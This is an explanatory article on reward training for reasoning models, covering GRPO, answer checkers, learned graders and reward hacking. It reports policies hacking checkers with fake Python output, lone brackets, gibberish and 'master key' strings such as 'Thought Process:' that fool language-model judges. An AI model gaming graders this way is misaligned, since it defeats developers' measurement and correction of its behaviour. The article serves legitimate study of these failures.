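# Rule-Based Correctness Rewards: Resistance to Reward Hacking and Loss of Variety in Reasoning Models

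## How a correctness reward trains a language model

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on problems whose answers a program can check. The model attempts a problem, the program compares its final answer with a known correct one, and the attempt earns a reward of 1 if the two match and 0 otherwise. Training then makes the rewarded attempts more likely. The name comes from the training recipe for Tülu 3, an open language model, and the method became popular after the Chinese company DeepSeek used it to train the reasoning model described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Most open reasoning models now rely on RLVR, according to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies on errors in these automatic checks.

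RLVR starts from a base model that has learned from a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) and can already solve some problems some of the time. All the training signal comes from whether the model's own attempts pass or fail the check, and RLVR provides no worked solutions to imitate.

### One problem, eight attempts

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) gives the problem 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, whose correct answer is 79.637, as an example of the tasks in its experiments with faulty checkers. The trainer puts the problem in a prompt, usually with an instruction to reason first and then write the final answer in a marked place, such as a box.

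Researchers call the model being trained the policy because it defines a probability distribution over all possible responses to any prompt. The trainer samples from this distribution several times, so the same prompt yields different responses. Each complete response is called a rollout. Developers commonly sample eight rollouts per problem, though some use 16 or 64. Of the eight rollouts below, the first seven are made up, and the last follows a transcript printed by Egashira and colleagues.

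| Rollout | What the response does | Final answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Works from left to right | 79.637 | 1 | +1.73 |
| 2 | Adds the two positive numbers, then subtracts | 79.637 | 1 | +1.73 |
| 3 | Loses a minus sign after the first step | 1401.875 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 4 | Subtracts the last number instead of adding it | −1401.875 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 5 | Stops after the first step | −661.119 | 0 | −0.58 |
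| 6 | Gets one digit wrong in the first step | 179.637 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 7 | Gets one digit wrong in the last step | 79.647 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 8 | Writes Python code and makes up its output | −33.054 | 0 | −0.58 |

The rewards come from an answer checker, a short hand-written program that finds the box, reads the number in it and compares it with 79.637. Researchers call this an outcome reward because it depends only on the final result. Rollout 7 is nearly right and rollout 5 is half finished, but both get the same 0 as the rollout with invented Python output.

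### From rewards to an update

The trainer still has to turn eight rewards into a change in the model. The most widely used method is GRPO, or group relative policy optimization. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on an earlier DeepSeek model for mathematics, introduced it as a cheaper variant of proximal policy optimization, then a standard algorithm for this kind of training. The older algorithm needs a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network and uses the average reward of the group instead. (DeepSeekMath's own rewards came from a learned reward model, a neural network that scores responses. The pairing of GRPO with simple right-or-wrong checks became popular a year later.)

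For each rollout GRPO computes an advantage, which measures how much better the rollout scored than its group:

A = (r − mean) / std

Here r is the rollout's reward, and mean and std are the average and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. With two correct rollouts out of eight, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, about +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, about −0.58. The eight advantages add up to zero.

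These figures depend slightly on how the code computes the standard deviation. If it divides by seven rather than eight, as statisticians often do for samples, the results are +1.62 and −0.54. *OR Else* (2026), a paper on a related training algorithm, lists this convention among the things that affect the estimate, along with group size and the spread of the rewards.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) simplifies the formula for rewards of 0 and 1. If p is the share of correct responses, a correct response gets an advantage of √((1 − p)/p) and a wrong one gets −√(p/(1 − p)). Rarer outcomes therefore carry more weight. If only one of the eight rollouts had been correct, its advantage would have been +2.65, and each of the others would have received −0.38. If seven had been correct, the single failure would have received −2.65 and each correct rollout +0.38.

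The advantage sets the direction and size of the update. For each token in a rollout, the trainer computes the parameter change that would make that token more probable in its context. It multiplies this change by the rollout's advantage, so a negative advantage makes the token less probable, and then combines the results over the whole group. In the outcome-reward version of GRPO, every token in a rollout has the same advantage. If rollout 1 included unnecessary steps before reaching 79.637, the tokens in those steps would also get an advantage of +1.73.

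Clipping and a divergence penalty keep the model from changing too fast. Clipping removes the incentive to push a token's probability further once it has moved by more than a set fraction from its value at sampling time. The penalty is on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution has moved from that of a reference model, often the model at the start of training. After the update, the trainer samples new rollouts from the changed policy and repeats the process. DeepSeek's main experiment ran for 10,400 steps, with 32 problems per step and 16 rollouts per problem.

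### Groups that teach nothing

If all eight rollouts had been wrong, every reward would equal the mean of 0, so every advantage would be 0. (Programs add a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing zero by zero.) The advantages would also be 0 if all eight had been right. In either case, the rewards would produce no update from that problem.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, give an exact formula for the update. When k of G rollouts are correct, the group's update before clipping and the KL penalty is √(k(G − k))/G times the difference between the direction that makes the correct rollouts more likely on average and the direction that does the same for the wrong ones. The multiplier √(k(G − k))/G is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. It is 0.5 when four of eight rollouts are correct, 0.433 for the group in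 the table, 0.331 when one of eight is correct, and 0 when all or none are correct.

Unanimous groups are common. If the policy solves a problem with probability p, a group of G rollouts is unanimous with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. For G = 8, that is about 10 percent at p = 0.25 and about 66 percent at p = 0.05, so most of the computation on hard problems is wasted. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems with measured success rates, and found that 44 percent of groups of eight would be unanimous.

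Developers have changed GRPO in several ways to deal with this, without changing where the reward comes from. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open-source training system, recommends sampling extra problems and discarding unanimous groups until the batch contains only mixed ones. A variant called Dr. GRPO still subtracts the mean but does not divide by the standard deviation, which shifts weight away from very hard and very easy problems. All else being equal, a group with one success in eight then has 44 percent of the influence of an evenly split group, compared with 66 percent under ordinary GRPO.

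### The update amplifies whatever the checker accepts

So far, "correct" has meant "accepted by the checker". As Bay and Yearick put it, "GRPO does not decide truth by itself". Its only information about what is true is the list of eight numbers it receives.

In one experiment, Egashira and colleagues altered a perfect arithmetic checker so that it also accepted any response containing the word "python". Under that rule, rollout 8 in the table gets a reward of 1. Three of the eight rollouts now count as successes, the mean reward rises to 0.375, and the advantages become +1.29 for the three accepted rollouts and −0.77 for the other five. Training previously pushed down the probability of the invented answer, −33.054. It now pushes it up as strongly as it does the two correct answers, which get a weaker push than before. In the real experiment, the policy learned to write Python-like code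 followed by an arbitrary number, and its rate of correct answers fell to almost zero.

Mroueh proved that, under idealized conditions, GRPO with a KL penalty raises the probability of success above that of the reference model. Each round of this idealized training finds the best policy for the current advantages, and the probability of success settles at a fixed point. If the reference model succeeds 25 percent of the time and the weight on the KL penalty is 1, Mroueh's formula gives about 77 percent after one round and about 81 percent at the fixed point. Gupta and Joshi point out that the proof holds for any reward of 0 or 1, so it guarantees only that responses become more likely to be accepted. Mroueh's solution multiplies the probability of every accepted response by the same factor, whether or not the response is correct. In this example, if a fifth of the accepted responses were wrong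 at the start, wrong but accepted responses would grow from 5 percent of all responses to about 16 percent at the fixed point.

A checker can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a wrong response that receives the reward, such as −33.054 under the checker that looks for "python". A false negative is a correct response that does not receive it, such as 79.6370 under a checker that compares characters one by one and would reject it because of the extra zero. Researchers study these errors using the true reward, the reward a faultless checker would give. The true reward for rollout 8 is 0, whatever reward the faulty checker gives.

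What counts as faultless depends on what the designer wants, which is usually a correct final answer. If the designer also wants sound reasoning, a right answer reached through flawed steps is a false positive, as Gupta and Joshi note.

Outside of experiments, the true reward is usually unavailable, since a developer who had a faultless checker would train with it. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that if the checker is the only source of feedback, no monitor can tell from the prompts, responses, rewards and gradients of a run whether it contains false positives, meaning wrong answers that the checker accepted. With the same checker, training runs in the same way and leaves the same records whether all the accepted answers are right or some are wrong. To find out, someone has to check a sample of the accepted answers by other means.

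### Reward hacking and its formal definition

Reward hacking means gaining reward without achieving what the designer wanted the reward to measure. The policy that learned to write fake Python output is an example. The update rule can produce such behavior just by making accepted responses more probable, so the term does not imply that the model intends it.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They compare a true reward with a proxy, the reward used in training. The pair is hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the expected proxy reward while lowering the expected true reward. Otherwise, the pair is unhackable.

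Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where the owner values each clean room equally. If the proxy rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but ignores the kitchen, the proxy and the true reward are an unhackable pair as long as the robot cleans a fixed set of rooms, because no choice of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. But if the proxy rewards only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the other two rooms, and lower on the true reward.

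Unhackability is a very demanding condition when policies can be random, as those of language models are. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over all such policies, a proxy and a true reward are unhackable only if they rank all policies in the same order, or if one of them gives every policy the same score and so is useless for training.

Suppose the proxy reward and the true reward agree on which policy is best and which is worst. A mixture follows the best policy some of the time and the worst one the rest. Suppose another policy, C, has the same proxy score as a mixture with 70 percent of the best policy, but the same true score as a mixture with only 50 percent. C then scores higher than the 60 percent mixture on the proxy and lower on the true reward, so the pair of rewards is hackable. The rewards are unhackable only if the two percentages match for every policy, and in that case they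 rank all policies identically.

An answer checker that accepts some responses and rejects others is therefore hackable on any single problem if it misjudges even one response. Suppose it makes a false positive by accepting the fake Python output. A policy that answers correctly half of the time and otherwise gives wrong answers that the checker rejects scores 0.5 on both the checker's reward and the true reward. A policy that answers correctly 40 percent of the time, writes the fake Python output 30 percent of the time and fails otherwise scores 0.7 with the checker, but its true score is only 0.4. False negatives have the same effect. Suppose the strict checker rejects the correct answer 79.6370, and a policy writes 79.637 in half of its responses, 79.6370 in another 40 percent and a wrong answer in the rest. It scores 0.5 with the checker, but its true score is 0.9. A policy that writes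 79.637 in 60 percent of its responses and is wrong in the rest scores higher with the checker, at 0.6, but its true score is also only 0.6.

This result does not imply that every imperfect checker ruins training. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" and stress that a hackable reward is far from certain to be hacked. The definition requires only that a bad pair of policies exists, not that training would ever move from one to the other. The theorem still applies if we consider only policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy, or only nearly deterministic policies, so these restrictions do not restore safety in their formal sense. The theorem therefore rules out a general guarantee of safety, but experiments are needed to show what happens in practice.

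Moya and colleagues apply the definition to RLVR and ask when training lowers the true reward. They assume that the checker never rejects a correct response. Let p be the probability that the checker accepts a response and q the share of accepted responses that are wrong. Training maximizes p, but the true reward is p(1 − q). If p rises from 0.50 to 0.60 while q rises from 0.10 to 0.30, a developer watching only the average reward would see progress, even though the true reward falls from 0.45 to 0.42. In general, the true reward falls whenever the loss from the growing share of wrong responses exceeds the gain from more responses being accepted.

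### Pass@k and the range of problems a model can solve

Reward hacking concerns wrong answers that earn a reward. Loss of variety is a separate concern that can arise even if the checker never errs, and it calls for a different measurement, pass@k, which is the chance that at least one of k sampled responses to a problem is correct. If a policy solves the arithmetic problem in a quarter of its attempts, its pass@1 is 25 percent and its pass@8 is 1 − 0.75⁸, or about 90 percent.

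In practice, the success rate p has to be estimated from a sample, and putting the observed rate into the formula 1 − (1 − p)^k gives results that are too low on average. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) instead takes n samples, counts the c correct ones, and computes the chance that k responses drawn from those n without replacement include at least one correct response. For the group in the table, with n = 8 and c = 2, this gives a pass@4 of 79 percent, while the first formula gives 68 percent.

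Comparing pass@1 with pass@k can reveal a loss that average accuracy does not show. Suppose one model always solves five of ten problems and never solves the rest, while a second model solves each of the ten in half of its attempts. Both have a pass@1 of 50 percent, but at k = 8 the first is still at 50 percent and the second is above 99. If training turned the second model into the first, its average score would stay the same even though it could no longer solve half of the problems.

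Pass@k does not directly measure variety in methods, however. Rollouts 1 and 2 in the table reach 79.637 by different routes, and a policy that kept only one of them could score just as well on this problem. Both routes also earn a reward of 1, so the reward does not distinguish between them. Researchers use the term "diversity collapse" for when a trained policy concentrates on only a few of the correct solutions it could once produce. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) uses the equations of GRPO and two related algorithms to derive that probability should concentrate on one dominant strategy.

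Correctness rewards thus raise two questions. How well do they resist hacking in practice, given that almost any error in the checker makes hacking possible in principle? And does training on them reduce the variety of what a model does, even when every reward is deserved?

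## Why designers prefer rules to learned graders

Before RLVR, the reward for training a language model usually came from a learned grader, a neural network that scores responses. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose which of two responses they prefer. The developer trains a reward model to predict these preferences, then trains the policy to score well on it. A learned grader can also be a network trained to judge whether an answer is correct, or an ordinary language model prompted to act as a judge.

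Learned graders can score essays, advice and other responses that no simple program could assess. But for mathematics and code, developers of reasoning models largely replaced them with short programs. The first reason DeepSeek gave was reward hacking.

### Tülu 3 swaps the reward model for a check

Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, introduced RLVR as a small change to RLHF that keeps the objective, including the KL penalty, but replaces the reward model with a function that returns 10 for a verifiably correct response and 0 otherwise. They described this as a simpler form of earlier methods and noted that other researchers had already used such rewards for mathematics alone. They extended the method to instruction following and made it the last stage of a general training recipe, after fine-tuning on example responses and on preferences.

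The training set had about 30,000 prompts. Half were mathematics problems from two standard collections, GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH (competition problems), and the function compared the extracted answer with the known one. The other half were instructions with constraints that a program can test, such as a sentence limit. This stage raised the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 84.3 to 87.6 percent on GSM8K and from 42.0 to 43.7 percent on MATH. The 70-billion-parameter model gained less than a percentage point on MATH and nothing on GSM8K, where it was already at 93.5 percent.

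Lambert and colleagues also tested whether adding the reward model's score to the reward from the check improved results. In experiments on GSM8K, they compared the combined reward with the check alone at six strengths of the KL penalty. The check alone gave better results on GSM8K, and adding the scores made the average over all benchmarks noisier. They advised, "Do Not Use the Scores from RM".

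They trained with proximal policy optimization, which uses a second network to estimate the expected reward. They still initialized this network from a reward model because that worked best. In that role, a learned grader affects how efficiently the policy learns but not which responses earn the reward.

Switching to rules did not solve every problem. When the team weakened the KL penalty, the policy moved further from its starting point and its average score across benchmarks usually fell. They also found over-optimized responses to the prompts with constraints. The function for such a prompt tests only the constraint, so a response with the right number of sentences gets the full reward regardless of its content.

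### DeepSeek's reward and the reasons for it

DeepSeek applied the same idea on a much larger scale. It trained R1-Zero, the experimental forerunner of R1, by reinforcement learning directly from a base model, without first fine-tuning it on example solutions. The reward was the sum of two parts with equal weight:

Reward = accuracy reward + format reward

The accuracy reward depends on whether the boxed answer matches the known one in mathematics, and on whether the code passes prepared tests in programming. The policy receives the format reward for putting its reasoning between the required tags, regardless of what the reasoning contains. During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent.

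*DeepSeek-R1* gives three reasons for not using neural reward models on reasoning tasks. They are susceptible to reward hacking in large-scale reinforcement learning, retraining them takes a lot of computing power, and they complicate the training pipeline. (The paper also argues that rewarding only outcomes leaves the policy free to explore, a claim that bears on variety.)

R1-Zero's run produced about 5.3 million responses, so a grader that wrongly accepted just one in 100,000 would have rewarded about 53 responses that didn't deserve it. On a hard problem, one such reward can have a large effect because GRPO gives rare successes more weight. A single accepted rollout in a group of 16 gets an advantage of about +3.87. An error that is rare at the start of training may therefore become more common.

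A developer who discovers the trick can label examples of it and retrain the grader, but the policy keeps changing and may start exploiting another weakness. Large graders also take a lot of compute to run, while comparing two numbers takes almost none. The reward model that DeepSeek later trained to score helpfulness had the same architecture as R1, which has 671 billion parameters.

*DeepSeek-R1* lists two grading methods as robust against hacking: rules, and language models that compare a response with a known correct answer. It recommends the second method for answers of a phrase or a sentence. DeepSeek used such a judge to select some of the solutions on which it later fine-tuned R1. On this account, learned graders are risky mainly when they have no reference answer to compare with.

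### Rising reward, falling Codeforces scores

DeepSeek's own example of reward hacking comes from training R1, which, unlike R1-Zero, was meant for general use. In the last stage of reinforcement learning, reasoning problems kept their rule-based rewards, while learned graders scored the responses to general requests.

For the helpfulness grader, DeepSeek used an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, to compare pairs of responses. The model judged each pair four times, with the responses in random order, and DeepSeek kept only pairs with a clear difference in score. It also kept the preferred and rejected responses comparable in length so that the grader would not simply learn to favor long answers. This produced 66,000 pairs. DeepSeek trained a second grader, for safety, on 106,000 prompts with responses labeled safe or unsafe.

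The policy still exploited the helpfulness grader. A graph in the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1* shows the grader's reward rising during training while the model's performance on Codeforces, a competitive programming site, declines. DeepSeek attributes this to biases or inaccuracies in the grader, which the policy can exploit without giving people what they want. DeepSeek therefore used general prompts and preference rewards only in the last 400 of the stage's 1,700 steps.

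This evidence is limited because the graph covers one case and Codeforces does not measure helpfulness. The decline shows that training on the learned reward damaged another skill, but human ratings of the responses would have tested more directly whether they had become less helpful.

The brief use of learned rewards seems to have helped. Over the whole final stage, R1's score rose from 62.1 to 87.6 on AlpacaEval 2.0 and from 75.6 to 92.3 on Arena-Hard, two benchmarks in which a language model compares responses to open-ended requests. Its Codeforces rating also rose, from 1746 to 2029. The Arena-Hard gain may somewhat overstate the improvement, because DeepSeek had used a prompt in that benchmark's format to produce the preference pairs.

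### Training one model with different graders

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compares a rule with a learned grader on the same task, which DeepSeek's example does not. The researchers used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B, an open base model with 7 billion parameters, on mathematics problems with known answers, and varied the source of the reward.

In one run, the reward came only from a widely used rule-based answer checker by Hugging Face. In others, whenever the checker rejected a response, a learned grader with 1.5 billion parameters compared the response with the reference answer and could accept it. The grader was meant to recover correct answers that the checker had rejected because of how they were written, since rule-based checkers rejected about 14 percent of correct answers in the team's tests.

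For this second check, the team tried a small DeepSeek reasoning model, both without any training for the job and after fine-tuning on examples of good judgments. They first tested both versions on a fixed set of responses that the rule had rejected. Fine-tuning improved the grader's precision (the share of accepted responses that are correct) and its recall (the share of correct responses that it accepts).

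Huang and colleagues estimated the true reward during training by having GPT-4o, a much larger OpenAI model, judge responses to 1,000 training problems at each checkpoint. In a separate check on 1,000 examples, its judgments agreed closely with those of two human annotators (a Cohen's kappa of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement).

| Source of the reward | Grader's precision on the fixed test | Grader's recall on the fixed test | Best average accuracy after training | Training reward compared with true reward |
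|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule alone | – | – | 55.0% | Close |
| Rule, then untrained grader | 0.68 | 0.49 | 57.3% | Close |
| Rule, then fine-tuned grader | 0.73 | 0.62 | 55.6% | Far apart from about iteration 450 |

The accuracy figures are averages over six mathematics benchmarks, on which the base model scored 41.0 percent. The fine-tuned grader did better on the fixed test than the model it was tuned from, but it was a worse source of reward. At about iteration 450, the training reward rose sharply and the true reward began to diverge from it. The true reward then fell steeply toward the end of the run. Benchmark accuracy also dropped, and training eventually collapsed.

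The policy had found two kinds of responses that the grader accepted: single characters, such as an opening curly bracket, and long stretches of gibberish. The grader accepted these even though it had the correct answer to compare with, so a reference answer protected it less than DeepSeek's account would suggest.

The 55.6 percent in the table understates the damage, because it comes from the run's best checkpoint. Someone watching only the training reward would have had no reason to stop there. On a second set of mathematics problems, accuracy fell from 58.7 to 55.5 percent with the fine-tuned grader, and the team also observed hacking on general science questions.

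The untrained grader, by contrast, improved on the rule alone by 2.3 points. It increased training time by 25.7 percent, but training longer with the rule alone did not make up the difference. On the science questions, where the rule recognized fewer than half of the correct answers, adding a second check raised accuracy by 3.6 points. Gupta and Joshi report a similar result for TinyV, another small grader that checks only responses a rule has rejected. TinyV added 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step about 6 percent longer, but its developers did not report how often it accepted wrong answers.

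The untrained grader may not have been any safer. Huang and colleagues attacked a range of graders with 13 kinds of fake answers to 471 problems. The untrained grader accepted meaningless symbols, such as a lone bracket, in 23.6 percent of cases, not much less than the fine-tuned version's 29.5 percent. It accepted gibberish more often than the fine-tuned version did, at 20.8 percent against 10.6 percent. The team suspects that the policy was too weak to find these flaws during training. Chance may also have played a part, since a policy has to produce a trick at least once before training can reinforce it. A stronger policy or a longer run might have hacked the untrained grader too.

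One learned grader, xVerify, held up in both tests. It has 3 billion parameters and gives its verdict directly, whereas the graders described so far write out some reasoning first. None of the six main types of attack fooled it more than 1.1 percent of the time. In training, its reward stayed within 0.004 of the true reward, and the trained model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME reached 21.7 percent, compared with 15.3 percent for the best checkpoint trained with the rule alone.

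Huang and colleagues offer two explanations. A fake answer can steer the reasoning that a grader writes before its verdict, which can't happen if the grader writes no reasoning. Training on plain correct-or-incorrect verdicts may also teach a grader to ignore superficial features of the text. They recommend using rules alone where the rules accept nearly all correct answers. Elsewhere, they recommend adding, as a second check, a learned grader that gives its verdict directly.

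### Master keys

The hacked grader in these experiments was small, but larger judges can also be hacked. Gupta and Joshi summarize tests by Zhao and colleagues of "master keys", short strings that can make a language-model judge approve a response that contains no answer. Some are single symbols, such as a colon, and others are phrases that commonly open a solution, such as "Thought Process:".

With these strings, the average false positive rate was 80.6 percent for Llama-3-70B and 66.8 percent for Qwen2.5-72B, two open models with about 70 billion parameters. It was 14.6 percent for GPT-4o and 6.0 percent for o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. All four models date from 2024, and newer judges may do better. But larger judges were not reliably safer, and even a 6 percent rate gives a policy many chances to find a trick over millions of attempts. In a training run with a susceptible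 judge, 94 percent of the policy's outputs ended up as the phrase "Thought Process:".

Zhao and colleagues also tried to fix the problem by cutting responses off early, labeling the fragments as incorrect, and training a judge on them. This reduced the false positive rate on the master keys to 0.1 percent, but they tested the new judge only on fixed examples and did not train a policy against it.

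Gupta and Joshi report that Li and colleagues tested a repair during training. With an ordinary judge that answered only yes or no, 5 of 10 training runs on MATH collapsed. In most of these, the policy settled on empty responses within about 170 steps. The researchers then searched for strings that fooled the judge and fine-tuned it to reject them. This prevented all eight of the collapses they had seen across two datasets. However, a new search found other strings that fooled the repaired judges 8.75 to 31 percent of the time. These results fit DeepSeek's concern about retraining, since each round can fix the known weaknesses and still leave others.

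Gupta and Joshi think designers are right to prefer rules, because answer-matching rules mostly err by rejecting correct answers, which does less harm than accepting wrong ones. They add that a learned grader is more dangerous than a rule only if the policy can learn to trigger its false positives. xVerify's results suggest that this risk depends on how the grader works, not only on whether it is a neural network.

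### Graders that score each step

A process reward model is a learned grader that scores each step of a solution. It could in principle give more precise feedback than an outcome reward, which credits every step of an accepted solution equally. DeepSeek tried this approach and lists it among its unsuccessful attempts.

*DeepSeek-R1* reports that it is hard to define a single step in general reasoning and hard to determine whether a step is correct. Automatic labels may be unreliable, and human labeling is too slow and expensive to scale up. The paper adds that a model-based step grader "inevitably leads to reward hacking". It still found such graders good at ranking finished responses and helpful in guiding a search for solutions, neither of which trains the policy on the grader's scores.

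Other experiments also suggest that policies learn to exploit learned graders, though they don't prove it is inevitable. In an experiment by Agrawal and colleagues, described in Gupta and Joshi's survey, a process reward model supplied the reward for whole responses. The policy's reward kept rising while its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 71 to 31 percent. In another experiment, researchers rephrased the responses of a policy trained against a step grader, and 43 percent of the gain in reward disappeared, so much of the apparent progress had come from wording that the grader scored highly.

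Agrawal and colleagues avoided the hacking by limiting the step grader's role. They used a rule for the reward and added the grader only when every rollout in a group had failed, because the policy learns nothing from such groups with a rule alone. In groups that contain a correct answer, the grader cannot override the rule.

### Tasks without a short answer to check

Rules work only when a program can check for success. The task usually needs a short, definite answer, such as a number, or a result that a program can test, such as code. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on mathematics, programming and logic, and its abilities were uneven as a result. It scored 77.9 percent on the 2024 AIME, compared with 39.2 percent for DeepSeek-V3, a conventional chat model built from the same base. But it scored much lower than DeepSeek-V3 on AlpacaEval 2.0, which covers open-ended requests (24.7 against 70.0),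 and on IFEval, which tests how well a model follows precise instructions (46.6 against 86.1).

R1-Zero's reasoning was also hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. Its base model had learned mostly from text in these two languages, and nothing in the reward favored using only one. For R1, DeepSeek added another rule-based reward, equal to the share of words in the reasoning that were in the target language. In a test on a smaller model, this reward kept the language consistent, whereas the reasoning became steadily more mixed without it. The reward hardly changed performance on mathematics but slightly lowered it on coding.

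Language mixing was relatively easy to fix because a program can count the words in each language, but no comparable program can measure how well an essay is written. For tasks like essay writing, DeepSeek relied on human-annotated examples and limited reinforcement learning to a few hundred steps. *DeepSeek-R1* describes scaling up pure reinforcement learning without a reliable reward as an open challenge.

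Rule-based checks can also be slow. Programs can test changes to large software projects, but the tests take so long that DeepSeek used little reinforcement learning for software engineering. It reports that R1 was not much better than DeepSeek-V3 on software engineering benchmarks.

Some researchers have tried to move beyond short answers without using a separate grader. Their reward is the probability that the policy assigns to a reference answer after its own reasoning. According to Gupta and Joshi, one such method, RLPR, separated good from bad responses on general questions better than a rule or a learned grader. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, RLPR scored about 0.90, the learned grader 0.69, and the rule 0.61. These methods still give too little credit to correct answers worded differently from the reference.

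### Rubrics as a substitute for an answer key

For open-ended tasks, developers often use rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good response. A rubric for a question about a child's fever might require the response to ask the child's age and say when to see a doctor. A language model judges whether the response meets each criterion, and the reward depends on which ones it meets. These judgments are narrower than an overall helpfulness score, but a learned grader still makes them.

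Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers used rubric rewards to train policies on medical and science questions. One judge graded the answers during training, and a panel of three leading models from different developers checked its verdicts. By the panel's standard, a weak judge accepted 10.3 percent of the medical criteria and 19.8 percent of the science criteria that it should have rejected.

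As training went on with the weak medical judge, the share of newly credited criteria that the response did not meet grew from 39 to 65 percent. Often the response met only part of a criterion with several requirements, or implied something it should have stated. The researchers saw no such growth with a strong judge.

A strong judge solved only part of the problem. When other judges compared complete responses without seeing the rubric, they chose the base model's on 78.4 percent of the prompts. The trained policy's responses covered more of the listed points but were less accurate, less concise and less relevant. The rubric had left out qualities that matter, and a better judge cannot add them because it only applies the listed criteria more accurately.

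Results also depend on how the rubric is written. In another study in the survey, policies trained with rubrics that drew on reference answers scored 35.9 on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, compared with 32.0 for policies whose rubrics were written without them.

Only some flaws in a judge lead to hacking. In one experiment, researchers deliberately gave judges eight biases. Policies learned to exploit six of them, after 68 to 478 training steps, and never exploited the other two. Biases less related to the task took longer to exploit.

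Hacking is also harder to detect on these tasks because there is no answer key. Researchers have to estimate the true reward with a "gold" judge, usually a stronger language model, which can have weaknesses of its own. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which judges of every size were hacked if they did not reason before giving a verdict. Policies trained against judges that did reason learned to write responses that fooled the gold judge too, and their high scores from it made the reasoning judges seem better. One of these policies reached a win rate of 89.6 percent on a creative-writing benchmark.

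## How answer checkers work and why they reject right answers

Even when a problem has a definite answer, comparing a response with the answer key is difficult because the same answer can be written in several ways. Suppose a problem asks for the chance of drawing a red card from a deck of 24 cards, 12 of which are red, and the key gives 1/2. A model might write 1/2, 0.5, 12/24, or "1/2." with the period from the end of a sentence. All four are right, but a checker that compares answers character by character accepts only the first.

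Most checkers for mathematics extract the final answer from the response, normalize it (convert it to a standard form) and compare it with the reference answer. *Math-Verify*, the Hugging Face checker that Huang and colleagues used in their training runs, works this way. A checker can reject a right answer at any of these three stages.

### Extracting the answer

A strict extractor looks only in the box or tags that the prompt specifies for the final answer. A more lenient one also searches for phrases such as "the answer is", or takes the last number in the response. Math-Verify tries search patterns in order, from the most specific to the most general. When a pattern matches in several places, Math-Verify starts with the last match and normally keeps the first one it manages to convert into a mathematical expression.

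If a response ends with "so the chance is 1/2" and has no boxed answer, a strict extractor returns nothing. A last-number rule that recognizes only whole numbers and decimals returns 2. It returns 24 if the model wrote 12/24, and 50 if the model added "or 50 percent". Later stages can't fix these mistakes because they work only on the extracted text.

Extraction errors have distorted published results. In *Re-evaluate Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct*, a 2024 thread about Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, the user ChuckMcSneed pointed out that the model scored much lower on the MATH benchmark than its base model. The leaderboard's staff replied that the grader gave credit for correct answers only if they appeared in one particular closing sentence. According to Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025), the company later re-graded all 3,751 submitted models. Gupta and Joshi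 report that answer extraction alone can shift MATH scores by up to 10 points.

### Normalizing and comparing

Normalization removes differences that don't affect the value of an answer. Math-Verify cleans up spaces and periods, drops units (10 cm becomes 10), reduces "x = 1" to 1, and repairs common errors in LaTeX, the typesetting code models usually use for mathematics. It then converts the result to an expression in SymPy, an open-source algebra program.

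Normalization can also remove information needed to match two answers. Huang and colleagues give "3 hours" and "180 minutes" as a pair that is hard for rules to match, and a normalizer that drops the units reduces them to 3 and 180. Math-Verify tries to convert percentages, so 10% becomes 0.1, which could cause a mismatch if the question asked for a percentage and the key just says 10.

Checkers then compare the two answers as text, as numbers or by algebra. The results below are for a reference answer of 1/2 and assume that the code can read fractions as numbers.

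| Extracted answer | As raw text | As text, after removing spaces and periods | As numbers | By algebra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | Match | Match | Match | Match |
| 0.5 | No match | No match | Match | Match |
| 12/24 | No match | No match | Match | Match |
| 1/2. | No match | Match | Match only if the period is gone | Match only if the period is gone |

Comparing numbers requires a tolerance because fractions such as 600/7 can't be written exactly as finite decimals. By default, the checker described in *(Math) Evalution*, the documentation for software from the university research group HKUST-NLP, allows a relative difference of one part in a billion. It therefore rejects 85.71, a rounded version of 600/7 that is off by about 50,000 parts in a billion. Whether 85.71 should count as correct depends on whether the question asked for an exact answer, and a checker that compares only the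 two answers doesn't have that information.

To compare answers by algebra, the program subtracts one expression from the other and checks whether the difference simplifies to zero. Math-Verify tries this after faster comparisons have failed, and stops if a calculation takes too long. But algebra can't help if the program misreads the notation. In one example from Huang and colleagues, the key used a symbol for the number of ways to choose 4 items from n, and the model wrote out the equivalent formula, n(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)/24. In another, the key gave an angle as π/4 and the model gave 45°. The rules rejected both answers.

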